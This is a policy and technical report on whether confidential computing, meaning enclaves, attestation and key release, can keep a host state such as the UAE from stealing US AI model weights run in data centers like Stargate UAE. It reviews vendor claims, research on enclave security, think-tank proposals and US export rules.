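# Confidential computing in foreign AI data centers: does it stop a host state or raise its costs?

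## Model weights in another country's data center, and what an enclave does

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that protect data while a processor works on it. Hospitals and drug companies use it to pool patient records that they could not otherwise share, and cloud companies sell it to customers who would rather not have to trust them. It has also entered the debate over American AI abroad. When a US developer runs its model on machines in a foreign country, that country's government, the host state, controls the land and makes the law that binds the staff. It can also replace the guards or cut the power. The developer wants to sell the model's answers from that building without letting the host state take the model.

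One such data center is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). It is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, for which G42 leads a consortium with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026). The first 200 megawatts are due this year, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* described that phase as almost finished.

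The company building the data center answers to the state's national security adviser, so the data center's owner and the host state are hard to tell apart in Abu Dhabi. None of this is evidence that anyone there plans to take a model. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promises to help allies gain access to AI "responsibly and securely" but does not mention confidential computing.

### Why a copy cannot be recalled

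Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are attractive to steal because running a model costs far less than training one. Training takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the computing power to run them, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. These figures are two years old and describe models that have since been superseded.

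A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. The developer's controls on users, such as refusing dangerous requests, watching for abuse or closing accounts, work only on servers it runs. The thief can remove the model's safety measures and retrain it for other purposes, and the developer cannot shut the copy down. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

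Theft of weights therefore differs from the seizure of a building or a rack of chips, which the developer knows about and a later settlement can reverse. A developer that discovers the theft can withhold its next model, and its government can retaliate, but neither response retrieves the file. RAND counts the file's size, which runs to terabytes, as a help to the defender because it makes unauthorized copying easier to spot or block. Size helps less when the party that wants the file owns the building and can carry a disk out.

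### One server, with and without an enclave

Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* uses the standard terms for the three states of data: at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, and in use. Ordinary encryption protects only the first two. A thief who steals an encrypted disk or taps an encrypted line can't read the data without the key. But a processor normally has to multiply the actual numbers, so a server must decrypt the weights before using them, and they stay readable in its memory for as long as the model is serving customers.

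A developer rents a virtual machine on a server in the foreign data center and loads the weights to run inference, which means using a trained model to answer requests. The physical machine's operating system can read the virtual machine's memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that lets several virtual machines share one computer. The cloud provider's administrative tools give its staff control over both. An administrator can therefore have the hypervisor write the virtual machine's memory to a disk and search it for the weights, without breaking any encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) adds that another tenant on the same machine or anyone with physical access might also read the weights, and that users' prompts and the model's replies are exposed in the same places.

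The same virtual machine can instead run inside an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a protected area of the processor that other software cannot enter, whatever its privileges. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide enclaves large enough to hold a whole virtual machine. Because the memory chips are outside the processor, the processor encrypts what the enclave stores there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each protected virtual machine gets its own temporary key, and an engine on the processor chip encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. An administrator who uses the hypervisor to copy the virtual machine's memory to disk now gets ciphertext. Someone who taps the wires between processor and memory should also get ciphertext, an assumption that researchers tested in 2025.

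The developer cannot look inside a machine on another continent, and any program can report that it is running in an enclave, so the developer relies on attestation. As the server starts, the hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads and signs a report of it with a secret attestation key, which the developer can trace to the chip's manufacturer. If the fingerprint matches the expected one, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights. Otherwise, the server holds only an encrypted file.

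Gu and colleagues traced how attestation works on Nvidia's H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing. Nvidia fuses a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its own firmware. The program that checks the chip follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's own, checks with an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked, and compares the 64 records in the attestation report with a list of permitted values. The developer therefore trusts Nvidia's factory and servers instead of the data center's staff. The records describe the chip's firmware and settings, but not the room it is in or who has the key to that room.

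### From the CPU to the GPU

An AI server has more than one processor. A CPU runs the operating system and organizes the work, and one or more GPUs do most of the arithmetic. Intel released its first CPU enclave in 2015, and Nvidia shipped the first protected GPU in 2023. Jang explains that CPU enclaves alone are not enough for AI, because the weights have to reach the GPU, and an attacker who can read the GPU's memory can take them.

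Protection on the GPU does not suffice either, because Nvidia's version cannot run by itself. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists a CPU with AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX among the requirements for using it. In outline, and following Gu and colleagues, the weights travel like this:

1. They arrive in the protected virtual machine on the CPU, which holds all sensitive code and data before the GPU gets any of it.
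2. Nvidia's driver, running inside that virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, and both sides derive their working keys from it.
3. The virtual machine encrypts the weights with one of those keys and leaves them in a staging buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can also read.
4. The GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

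The H100 holds the weights unencrypted in its own memory, behind a firewall. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by probing the whole address range through which a host normally reads the GPU's control registers. With protection on, 99.78 percent of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and Nvidia has not published what those fields are for. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also leaves the direct links between GPUs unprotected, so GPUs working together have to communicate through the host. Nvidia's later Blackwell GPUs encrypt both their memory and the links.

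The virtual machine on the CPU sees the weights first and has full authority to configure the GPU, and Gu and colleagues conclude that whoever compromises it undermines the GPU's protection too. An attacker who defeats Intel's or AMD's enclave therefore doesn't need to attack Nvidia's chip. As Asad and Grunseid describe, the developer can request a report from each processor. A genuine GPU report verifies only the GPU, so the developer needs the CPU's report to establish whether the software sending it data is the developer's own or an impostor's.

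Gu and colleagues tested the H100 with an AMD processor, and Asad and Grunseid tested a Blackwell GPU with an Intel one. The systems announced for Abu Dhabi pair Blackwell GPUs with Grace, Nvidia's own CPU, and neither experiment shows how the arrangement carries over to that pair. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, found that a well-configured inference server lost only about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, while a badly configured one lost 30 to 40 percent. They say they did not examine whether the protection holds.

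### How close the host can get

A host state can get closer to a server than a hacker can, and the worth of an enclave depends on the distance.

Remote software control means control of everything an administrator can reach from a desk, including the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the machine. Enclaves are designed mainly to withstand it. Gu and colleagues' threat model for Nvidia's system, which sets out the attackers and attacks the system should resist, assumes that the attacker controls all of these. They also cite a dozen papers and reviews on the security of AMD's and Intel's enclaves, many of which report attacks, and the makers have to fix such flaws with updates. In Abu Dhabi, where American companies are to operate the cluster, the host state would not have this control from the start. It would have to break in or find someone on the staff to help.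 Jang mentions local employees whom a state might compel to cooperate with its intelligence services.

A cleaner or a repair technician has brief physical access. RAND cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed devices that recorded keystrokes. In a server hall, such a visitor might plug in a device, or freeze the memory modules with liquid nitrogen and read the data that remains in them. Memory encryption directly counters the freezing attack, because the remaining data is ciphertext. The visitor also has little time, since the server has to be running again and look untouched before anyone checks.

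A host state that keeps the machine has no time limit. It can take the machine apart, move the chips to a laboratory and ruin as many as it needs to while learning. RAND lists drilling, acid, electromagnetic probing and irregular clock signals among the methods for getting into protected hardware, and considers them within the reach of skilled state actors. As an example of how a state might get the hardware, RAND cites the 2021 Myanmar coup, when soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A government acting on its own territory may need only a court order. RAND adds that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and that organizations in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home will find their weights "significantly harder" to secure.

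Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, covers only part of this last situation. It includes an attacker with physical access to the machine who taps the connection between CPU and GPU or pulls the GPU out of its slot. It excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", such as opening the chip's package to probe the circuits or memory inside. It also excludes availability, which no enclave guarantees, so the host can still shut the server down at any time.

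### Assurance claims and cost claims

Claims about what these protections achieve come in two forms, which need different evidence. An assurance claim is that a named attacker will fail, such as "The host state cannot obtain the weights from the example server." A cost claim is that the attacker must spend more, wait longer or run a greater risk of detection, such as "To obtain the weights, the host state would have to take the example server out of service for weeks, and the developer would probably notice."

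A single successful attack by the host state would disprove the claim that an enclave stops it. The claim that an enclave raises the state's costs would still hold, but it would need to include the cost of that attack, which may be low.

Technical writing shifts between claiming that confidential computing prevents an attack and claiming that it makes the attack difficult, without marking the change. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes enclaves as preventing access "even from the operating system or the physical hardware owner", and Asad and Grunseid write that an operator can run the workload "without being able to read or alter it". Both are claims of prevention, and both come from the opening pages of speed studies, which explain the technology before measuring it. Jang makes the weaker claim that forging attestation reports is "very difficult". Gu and colleagues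 also appeal to difficulty when they explain why the threat model omits the opening of chips, calling such attacks challenging and risky, with a high chance of destroying the silicon. The assurance covers only the attacks in the threat model, which leaves others out partly because they are hard to carry out.

How hard these attacks are depends on the attacker. RAND warns against using market prices to estimate what an attack costs. It cites the estimate that an exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that has already paid for laboratories, staff and techniques spends far less than that on each further use. For the server in the example, the relevant cost is what the host state would have to spend beyond what it already has, divided by the number of identical servers on which the same method works.

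## What proposals for Gulf and other foreign data centers say the requirement would achieve

Few public proposals for the Gulf mention enclaves, so they rarely claim that enclaves would stop a host state or raise its costs. Of nine publications from December 2024 to July 2026 that discuss sending American chips or models abroad, two mention confidential computing or trusted execution environments, and neither proposes the technology as a way to keep model weights from the host state.

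The export licences and company contracts for these sites are not public, and either could contain such a requirement. So although the count is good evidence about the public debate, it is weak evidence about whether the machines in Abu Dhabi must use confidential computing.

### Keeping foreign governments out of Emirati data

In late 2024 a group of American researchers visited the UAE, interviewed officials and executives, and toured a data center that G42 had built for Microsoft. Four of them described the trip in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Of the Gulf papers, only this one mentions confidential computing by name.

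Microsoft and Core42, G42's cloud business, were developing a "sovereign cloud" for the UAE's government and regulated industries, which must keep sensitive data in the country. Core42's software runs on Microsoft Azure's confidential computing service and encrypts all the data. As a result, CSIS reports, the data can be "accessed—but not read—by foreign governments" that have legal power over cloud companies, such as the United States under the CLOUD Act and China under its data laws.

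G42's healthcare company, M42, which has collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project, is an example of how this should work. If an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over M42's records, Microsoft could comply, and investigators would receive ciphertext. One G42 representative told the researchers that this way the company could obey foreign data laws while keeping the data unreadable.

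G42's assurance claim is about protecting the UAE from a foreign government. For model weights the positions are reversed, because the American developer holds the key and needs to keep out the owner of the building. The attacks also differ, since a court order reaches Microsoft's lawyers and administrators, who work through software, while the host state can get physical access to the server. Even if G42's claim is entirely correct, it is not evidence that the same hardware would protect OpenAI's weights in Abu Dhabi. The claim also assumes that Microsoft cannot obtain the keys, since a court could demand those too.

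G42 already wants enclaves for its own data, which suggests it would have little reason to refuse an American requirement to install them.

### Checking on exported chips

The second publication to name the technology is CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Its subject is hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are components in AI chips that help to enforce rules about who uses the chips and for what. CNAS gives three examples:

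- Location verification: a server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.
- Offline licensing: the chip uses up a licence as it computes, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out.
- Bandwidth limits: the chip can communicate at high speed with only a certain number of others, so a buyer cannot combine enough of them to train a frontier model.

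According to CNAS, a design that uses enclaves could let an outside party "verify how the chip is being used" without secret surveillance or theft of intellectual property. The claimed benefit is detecting misuse by whoever holds the chip. CNAS is concerned about smugglers, such as one who reportedly ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, kept them in a data center there for inspectors to see, and then sent them on to China.

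CNAS treats the protection of model weights as a side benefit. It expects research on securing these mechanisms to help AI companies protect their weights too, because much of the threat model is the same. It also warns, more plainly than any of the other eight publications, that commercial mechanisms are "not typically designed to defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access". CNAS therefore recommends government funding for research, new standards, and export rules that reward chipmakers for adding security features. It considers country-level location checks ready for use now and wants more research before anyone relies on hardware mechanisms for higher stakes.

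CNAS describes a kind of attacker that today's products are not built to stop, and a host state fits that description. The three example mechanisms would not reveal a theft of weights either. A chip that never leaves Abu Dhabi would answer every location signal on time, even while someone copied the model from the machine around it.

### What the Gulf papers ask for

Most of the writing on the Gulf deals followed President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, and China is the attacker it has in view. That month Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, listed five protections that a strong deal could include. Companies receiving large numbers of chips would:

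1. cut their financial ties to China, Russia and other adversaries, and remove those countries' technology;
2. follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely, and meet the standard that Washington sets for contractors with unclassified data;
3. keep Chinese customers from using the chips remotely to train advanced models or for military and intelligence purposes;
4. ask the US government before passing chips on;
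5. report regularly on the chips' location and security.

Only the second item directly concerns model weights, and the level of protection it requires is that for unclassified material. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat of refusing future export licences Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips last only three to five years. They want information-sharing and verification so that American officials would learn of a violation.

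The threat of withholding future chips works well against a buyer who resells chips, because an inspector can count them and the buyer will want more. It works less well against theft of model weights, because the stolen copy can run on chips already delivered and Washington can punish only a theft that it discovers.

The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, interviewed two specialists in the same month. Janet Egan of CNAS thought that inspections, and perhaps chips that report their location, could manage smuggling "pretty well". She worried more about Chinese customers renting computing power through shell companies, and wanted checks on customers that go beyond paperwork. Georgia Adamson, one of the CSIS researchers who had visited the UAE, called the security controls there robust in many ways. She was also concerned about what the Gulf governments would do with the technology,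 given their records of surveillance and human rights abuses, but she did not raise the possibility that they would steal a model.

Other proposals focus even less on the servers themselves. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* lists theft of American intellectual property among the risks, but the conditions it suggests are less Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies and the use of American cloud services in place of Chinese ones. The New Lines Institute (2026) proposes making chip trackers part of the rules between the two countries, with two tiers of regulation that depend on how often and when chips go astray. The Middle East Institute wants Washington to publish its security requirements, which should cover everything from physical site security to "the prevention of technology leakage to restricted nations".

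These papers grew out of the debate over export controls on chips. They focus on the risk that China will use American chips through a careless or complicit host state, and they rarely discuss a host that copies a model for its own use.

Just Security's 2025 article *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* considers how the Gulf states might act if they thought the United States was breaking its side of the deal, or if AI became too important to leave under foreign control. They could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. The article also mentions "data embassies", which would put the data in a Gulf data center under American jurisdiction. The United States would then consider a seizure unlawful, but it would be no harder to carry out. It was unknown whether American officials had adopted the idea.

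Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a survey of the Gulf deals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writes that the host country usually owns the buildings through a local partner. He warns that without clear legal terms, the host's sovereignty over physical assets may override American influence. He lists exposure of model weights as a risk of any deployment abroad and concludes that governance measures "can reduce, but will likely not eliminate, this risk". His recommendations include "attestations", by which he means a customer's declarations about what it will use the technology for, not the signed hardware reports of the same name.

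The latest of the nine, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), warns that cyber theft of model weights may become harder to prevent because a new export rule reduces US oversight.

The table gives the wording in each publication that comes closest to a claim about security. "Stop", "raise cost" and "detect" are this report's labels, not the publications' own terms.

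| Author | Date | Wording | Attacker named | Claim | Physical access by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | December 2024 | "verify how the chip is being used" | Smugglers, China, well-resourced attackers | Detect | Physical access is a stated weakness, but the host is not named |
| CSIS | 2025 | "accessed—but not read—by foreign governments" | Foreign governments with power over cloud companies | Stop, for the UAE's data | No |
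| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | May 2025 | "protect U.S. technology and intellectual property from being stolen or misused" | China, Russia, other adversaries | Detect, then withhold chips | No |
| The Cipher Brief | May 2025 | "pretty well managed with things like inspections and safeguards" | China | Detect | No |
| Just Security | 2025 | "what physical and cyber security conditions it will attach to the chips" | China, and the host as a possible seizer of chips | Unclear | Seizure only |
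| Lawfare | 2025 | "impose clear conditions on both Emirati and Saudi entities" | Mainly China | Unclear | No |
| Chavez | October 2025 | "can reduce, but will likely not eliminate, this risk" | A host that passes chips or models to others | Reduce risk, closest to raising cost | Control of the buildings, not tampering |
| Middle East Institute | January 2026 | "the prevention of technology leakage to restricted nations" | Restricted nations | Unclear | Site security only |
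| Just Security | July 2026 | "less visibility, legal authority, and freedom of maneuver" | Cyber thieves, China | Unclear | No |

Three of the nine proposals make a claim about detection, one about stopping an attacker and one about reducing risk, while four leave the effect unclear. Most of these claims concern safeguards in general, and only two concern enclaves in particular. CSIS reports that enclaves stop foreign governments, and CNAS suggests that they help with detection. None of the nine argues that enclaves would raise a host state's costs of stealing weights, and none describes a host opening a server to get the weights. Such arguments come from chip vendors and from general work on protecting weights, such as RAND's 2024 report, and applying them to Abu Dhabi requires adding the local facts.

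### Company statements about the UAE sites

Microsoft has the most detailed publicly known arrangement. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the two companies signed what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which their governments helped negotiate. The text is not public. According to Chavez, it commits G42 to American export controls and to safeguards against diverting Microsoft's technology. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and breaches can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts.

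Those penalties would support a claim that a host state's costs rise. Nobody outside the two companies can say how large the penalties are. They fall on G42, whose chairman, the UAE's national security adviser, would have to weigh them against the value of the model.

Microsoft has also said that it considered a "vault-within-a-vault" to physically and logically isolate the advanced chips and model weights inside the data center. Chavez reports this as an idea under consideration, and it is the nearest thing to a public company proposal for protecting weights in the building. Chavez also describes Microsoft's part of G42's data centers as a "Microsoft-operated enclave". Here "enclave" means an area where Microsoft runs the cloud under the terms of an American export licence, not a feature of the processors. An inner vault would hinder G42's staff and visitors but would do less against a government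 that could order it opened.

G42 has made the strongest promise. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said at a Dubai technology fair in October 2024 that the UAE had shown "how we can guarantee the safety and security of this technology". In the remark, which CSIS quotes, he did not specify an attacker or a method.

G42 also gave the CSIS researchers documents listing its controls, including more than 100 measures from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue, inspections, computer monitoring and stricter checks on customers who train frontier models. The researchers found the controls plausible and typical of commercial practice, though they could not fully verify them. They doubted that commercial controls in either the UAE or the United States would be enough against a state, giving China as their example, because such controls are usually meant to address privacy and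 cybercrime. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe reports of years of covert hacking by the Emirati government and a firm called DarkMatter, and say that G42 reportedly absorbed much of that firm. They do not discuss what that history might mean for a model stored in the data center when they assess it.

The controls burden G42, and one executive told the researchers that compliance had made the company's costs too high and was driving customers to competitors.

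OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE does not mention confidential computing. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no agreement for that site like the one between Microsoft and G42, and the details of who would oversee what were still pending. Under the preliminary agreement between the US and UAE governments, about 400,000 of the 500,000 chips a year that might go to the UAE were for American companies operating there, and those chips are the most likely to hold the weights of American models.

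### What Washington has required in public

The US government came closest to a public rule on weights abroad with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its aim, as quoted by the law firm Freshfields, was to have the weights of the most advanced American models stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions". The rule placed export controls on some weights in their own right. BIS warned cloud companies that if they helped a foreign-headquartered firm train a model with controlled weights, there was a substantial risk that the weights would leave the country "due to their digital nature".

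The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. It relied on agreements with individual countries instead. According to the White House, the UAE promised "stringent measures" against diversion of the technology, but Adamson told The Cipher Brief that the details were still unclear.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", a phrase that does not specify whether the requirements cover model weights or enclaves.

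Press reports differ on how many chips this covered. The US Commerce Department wrote that "both companies are receiving approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The best reading is 35,000 for each company, or up to 70,000 in all, although the sentence lacks the word "each". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, added that word after receiving the statement by email, and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), citing the department, also gives each company the equivalent of 35,000. The confusion probably comes from articles such as Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025), which quotes the same sentence but values "a total of 35,000" chips at about $1 billion.

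Commerce said that BIS was discussing the requirements with the two companies and would monitor their compliance. Two months later, the Middle East Institute still called them a "vague mandate". The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, also found them unclear and doubted that BIS had the resources to enforce them after layoffs and a $20 million budget cut in 2025. Hardware attestation would suit an understaffed agency better than most requirements because a program can check the reports remotely, but there is no public sign that BIS asked for it.

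Just Security reports that G42 and other Emirati companies can now buy the most advanced chips and host frontier models without the security conditions that Commerce had imposed on earlier shipments. The change follows a rule, published on July 14, 2026, that moved the UAE from export-control groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which includes traditional American allies in Europe and Asia. Only a "first batch" of chips, of unstated size, had reached G42 when Commerce published the rule.

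Just Security mentions no condition on weights or enclaves in the rule, and says that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. The article is a commentary that does not go through the rule clause by clause, so it may have left out a narrow condition. Such a condition is unlikely to have survived from the earlier approvals, however. According to the article, the limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centers were terms of export licences and lapsed when the licences no longer applied. Any enclave requirement in G42's licences would have lapsed too. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which would give Washington another means of oversight. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment, so Humain's conditions presumably still stand.

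In the UAE, the decision now lies mainly with the companies that own the weights. OpenAI or Microsoft can refuse to send a decryption key to any server that fails attestation, whatever the export rules require. They can also write this condition into their contracts with G42.

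## The case that enclaves keep the host out

A developer that sends its decryption key only to machines that pass attestation can make a stronger claim than any of the Gulf papers do. Even if the host state controlled all the data center's software outside the enclave and every administrator worked for it, it would still fail to get the weights. This claim covers only attacks through software. Intel and AMD exclude attacks that need physical access from their threat models, as SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports.

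### What vendors promise about operators

Chip vendors claim most firmly that enclaves keep the host out. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says the biggest risk for companies that own models is theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner. With confidential computing, the host "can run the service, but it cannot read the model", according to Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*. Another Nvidia page says the model's owner keeps "exclusive control of model weights" on a customer's premises, and Nvidia's *What Is Confidential Computing?* offers owners "cryptographic assurance" on machines that belong to someone else. Dell and SpaceXAI already use the technology to secure models on business customers' premises, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

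Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* gives the most precise version. It says that no one with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network, data center or support should be able to see the weights "through normal platform control", which limits the promise to the tools an administrator ordinarily has. The page also excludes side channels (leaks through such things as timing or traces left in a processor's cache), faulty code inside the enclave, and a compromised administrator of the key service.

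Amazon designed its Nitro System to give its own operators no access and wrote that guarantee into its service terms, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Outsiders find such a guarantee hard to check, so a third party examined Amazon's. Cohere, which sells access to its language models, similarly promises in its *Security Model* that prompts and replies stay protected "even from the operator of the underlying infrastructure". Terms of service let a customer sue the company if an employee breaks them, but they do not bind a government.

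The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that defines confidential computing, claims less than the advertising does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote its goal as reducing the platform owner's access until that path is "not an economically or logically viable attack". The industry's own definition is therefore partly a claim that an attack would cost too much.

### Releasing the key, step by step

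Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt the enclave design it produced with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. Under the design's threat model, the attacker has complete control of every machine and network outside the enclave, including the machine on which the enclave runs. A host state with full software control is in the same position. The steps below combine this design with Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*.

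1. The developer encrypts the weights and ships the file to the data center. The host can copy it, but without the key it holds only ciphertext.
2. The server starts an enclave from a software image that the developer has approved. The host could substitute an image that writes the weights to a disk, but the hardware measures the image as it loads, and a different image has a different fingerprint. The host could also start the genuine image in debug mode, which lets an outsider watch the program run, so the key service has to refuse enclaves in that mode.
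3. The key service sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs a report that contains both the number and the fingerprint. The host cannot write its own report without the attestation key. Nor can it replay a report that it recorded earlier, because the number would be wrong.
4. The key service compares the report with its approved list. Nvidia's verifier rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates. The host could offer a genuine enclave of an older version with a known hole, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Only an up-to-date list stops it.
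5. The key service sends the key to that enclave alone. The host's own programs carry the enclave's traffic, so the host sees every message. The enclave therefore creates a temporary pair of keys, puts the public one in the signed report and keeps the private one. The service encrypts the weights' key with the public one, and only the enclave can open the result.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and answers requests. Memory encryption keeps the host from reading them, and the enclave can communicate only through one predefined tunnel. The host could still send malformed requests in the hope of taking over the program, and here the defense is the quality of the code, which must return the model's outputs and nothing else.

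After step 1, the host has the whole file in encrypted form and needs to steal only a key of a few dozen bytes, so the file's size no longer hinders theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call one version of this attack "harvest now, decrypt later", in which a thief stores the ciphertext until the key service fails or someone breaks the cipher. They advise developers against using the same key for too many copies of a model.

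Step 2 proves that the approved image is running, but the developer must make sure the image deserves approval. If a library inside it contains hidden code that leaks the weights, the fingerprint will still match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a small program with few outside components. All parties should be able to inspect its source code, compile it themselves and compare the result with the file in use. The program holds no secrets of its own, since the host can take it apart.

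The location of the key service matters as much as any of the steps. In Nvidia's flow, the developer loads its keys into a service on the customer's premises, which in Abu Dhabi would be the building that the developer distrusts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic object that if anyone but the model's owner controls the service, and only software policies protect it, that party can decrypt the weights and the assurance fails. Nvidia's threat model does allow for a separate key-release authority and for special hardware to hold the keys, which would help against software attacks.

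Running the key service on the developer's own machines in another country avoids the problem, but the developer must then secure the internet connection and build the service well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe keeping the key inside the enclave from the moment the key is created, which RAND in effect requires for its two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5. That is difficult with some current enclaves, which have nowhere permanent to store a key. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs the key, and logging every release of the key.

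### Arguments for the claim

Without an enclave, the host's easiest way to get the weights is to have an administrator copy the server's memory remotely, which leaves little trace. Key release prevents this. *Confidential LLM Inference* concludes that enclaves are currently the only practical way to protect a running language model from administrators and other tenants. The alternative, computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, is not yet fast enough for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, also accepts that hardware isolation can protect a provider's model on a machine the customer controls, but lists side channels as a long-known limitation.

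An essay on the forum LessWrong, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, points out that when one enclave holds both the weights and the users' queries, stealing the weights requires breaking the same protections that keep the queries private. Banks and hospitals that use the model have their own reasons to want those protections tested and repaired, and the model's developer benefits from their scrutiny.

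Enclaves also encrypt data the same way on every server, while guards and audits vary from one shift to the next. Nvidia reports minimal loss of speed on its Blackwell GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid reported the same for a well-configured server, so a developer has little reason to leave some machines unprotected. But identical servers have identical flaws, so a software attack that works on one probably works on all.

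The argument most relevant to a host state is that when attestation fails, software withholds the key without anyone having to decide. Cloud providers normally rely on background checks, access audits and divided networks, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclave, classes as "administrative rather than cryptographic". A government can threaten a guard or serve an order on an administrator, but it can't do either to a program in another country that compares two fingerprints.

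People still write the approved list, however, and decide when to change it. If researchers publish a flaw in the processors at Abu Dhabi, the developer must either refuse keys to every unrepaired server, which may shut down a service customers pay for, or accept the risk for a few weeks. The host state could also recruit someone who runs the key service, whatever country that person works in.

The developer's choice of setup can also make it necessary to trust administrators again. In one arrangement that Nvidia describes for AI labs operating dedicated machines, the trust boundary excludes the building's owner but includes the lab's host software and administrators. That would be a natural choice at Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and Oracle are to run the cluster. It would keep G42 out, but a local administrator whom the state had recruited could be inside the boundary. Running the model in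 a confidential virtual machine, which the host software cannot read, would exclude that administrator too.

### What the claim depends on

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the dangers into systemic risks, which come with the chips and software a developer buys, and introduced risks, which the developer creates by assembling them badly. Introduced risks include a key policy that lets some other machine request decryption and a compromised computer that the developer uses to build the enclave's software. Security reviews and simulated attacks can find these mistakes, and the developer can correct them itself.

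A developer has less control over systemic risks, such as flaws in the processor, code planted at the vendor and theft of the keys behind attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to watch for published flaws and install patches promptly. For models at SL5, they cite RAND's recommendation to employ specialists who look for unknown flaws. The assurance claim therefore depends on a sound processor, an uncompromised vendor and secure keys, none of which the developer can guarantee.

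The enclave has to work as its maker describes, which outsiders have trouble checking for Nvidia's GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that the only open-source component was the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. The researchers pieced together the rest from scattered documents and experiments, and for some components they could offer only reasoned speculation. They found security weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia.

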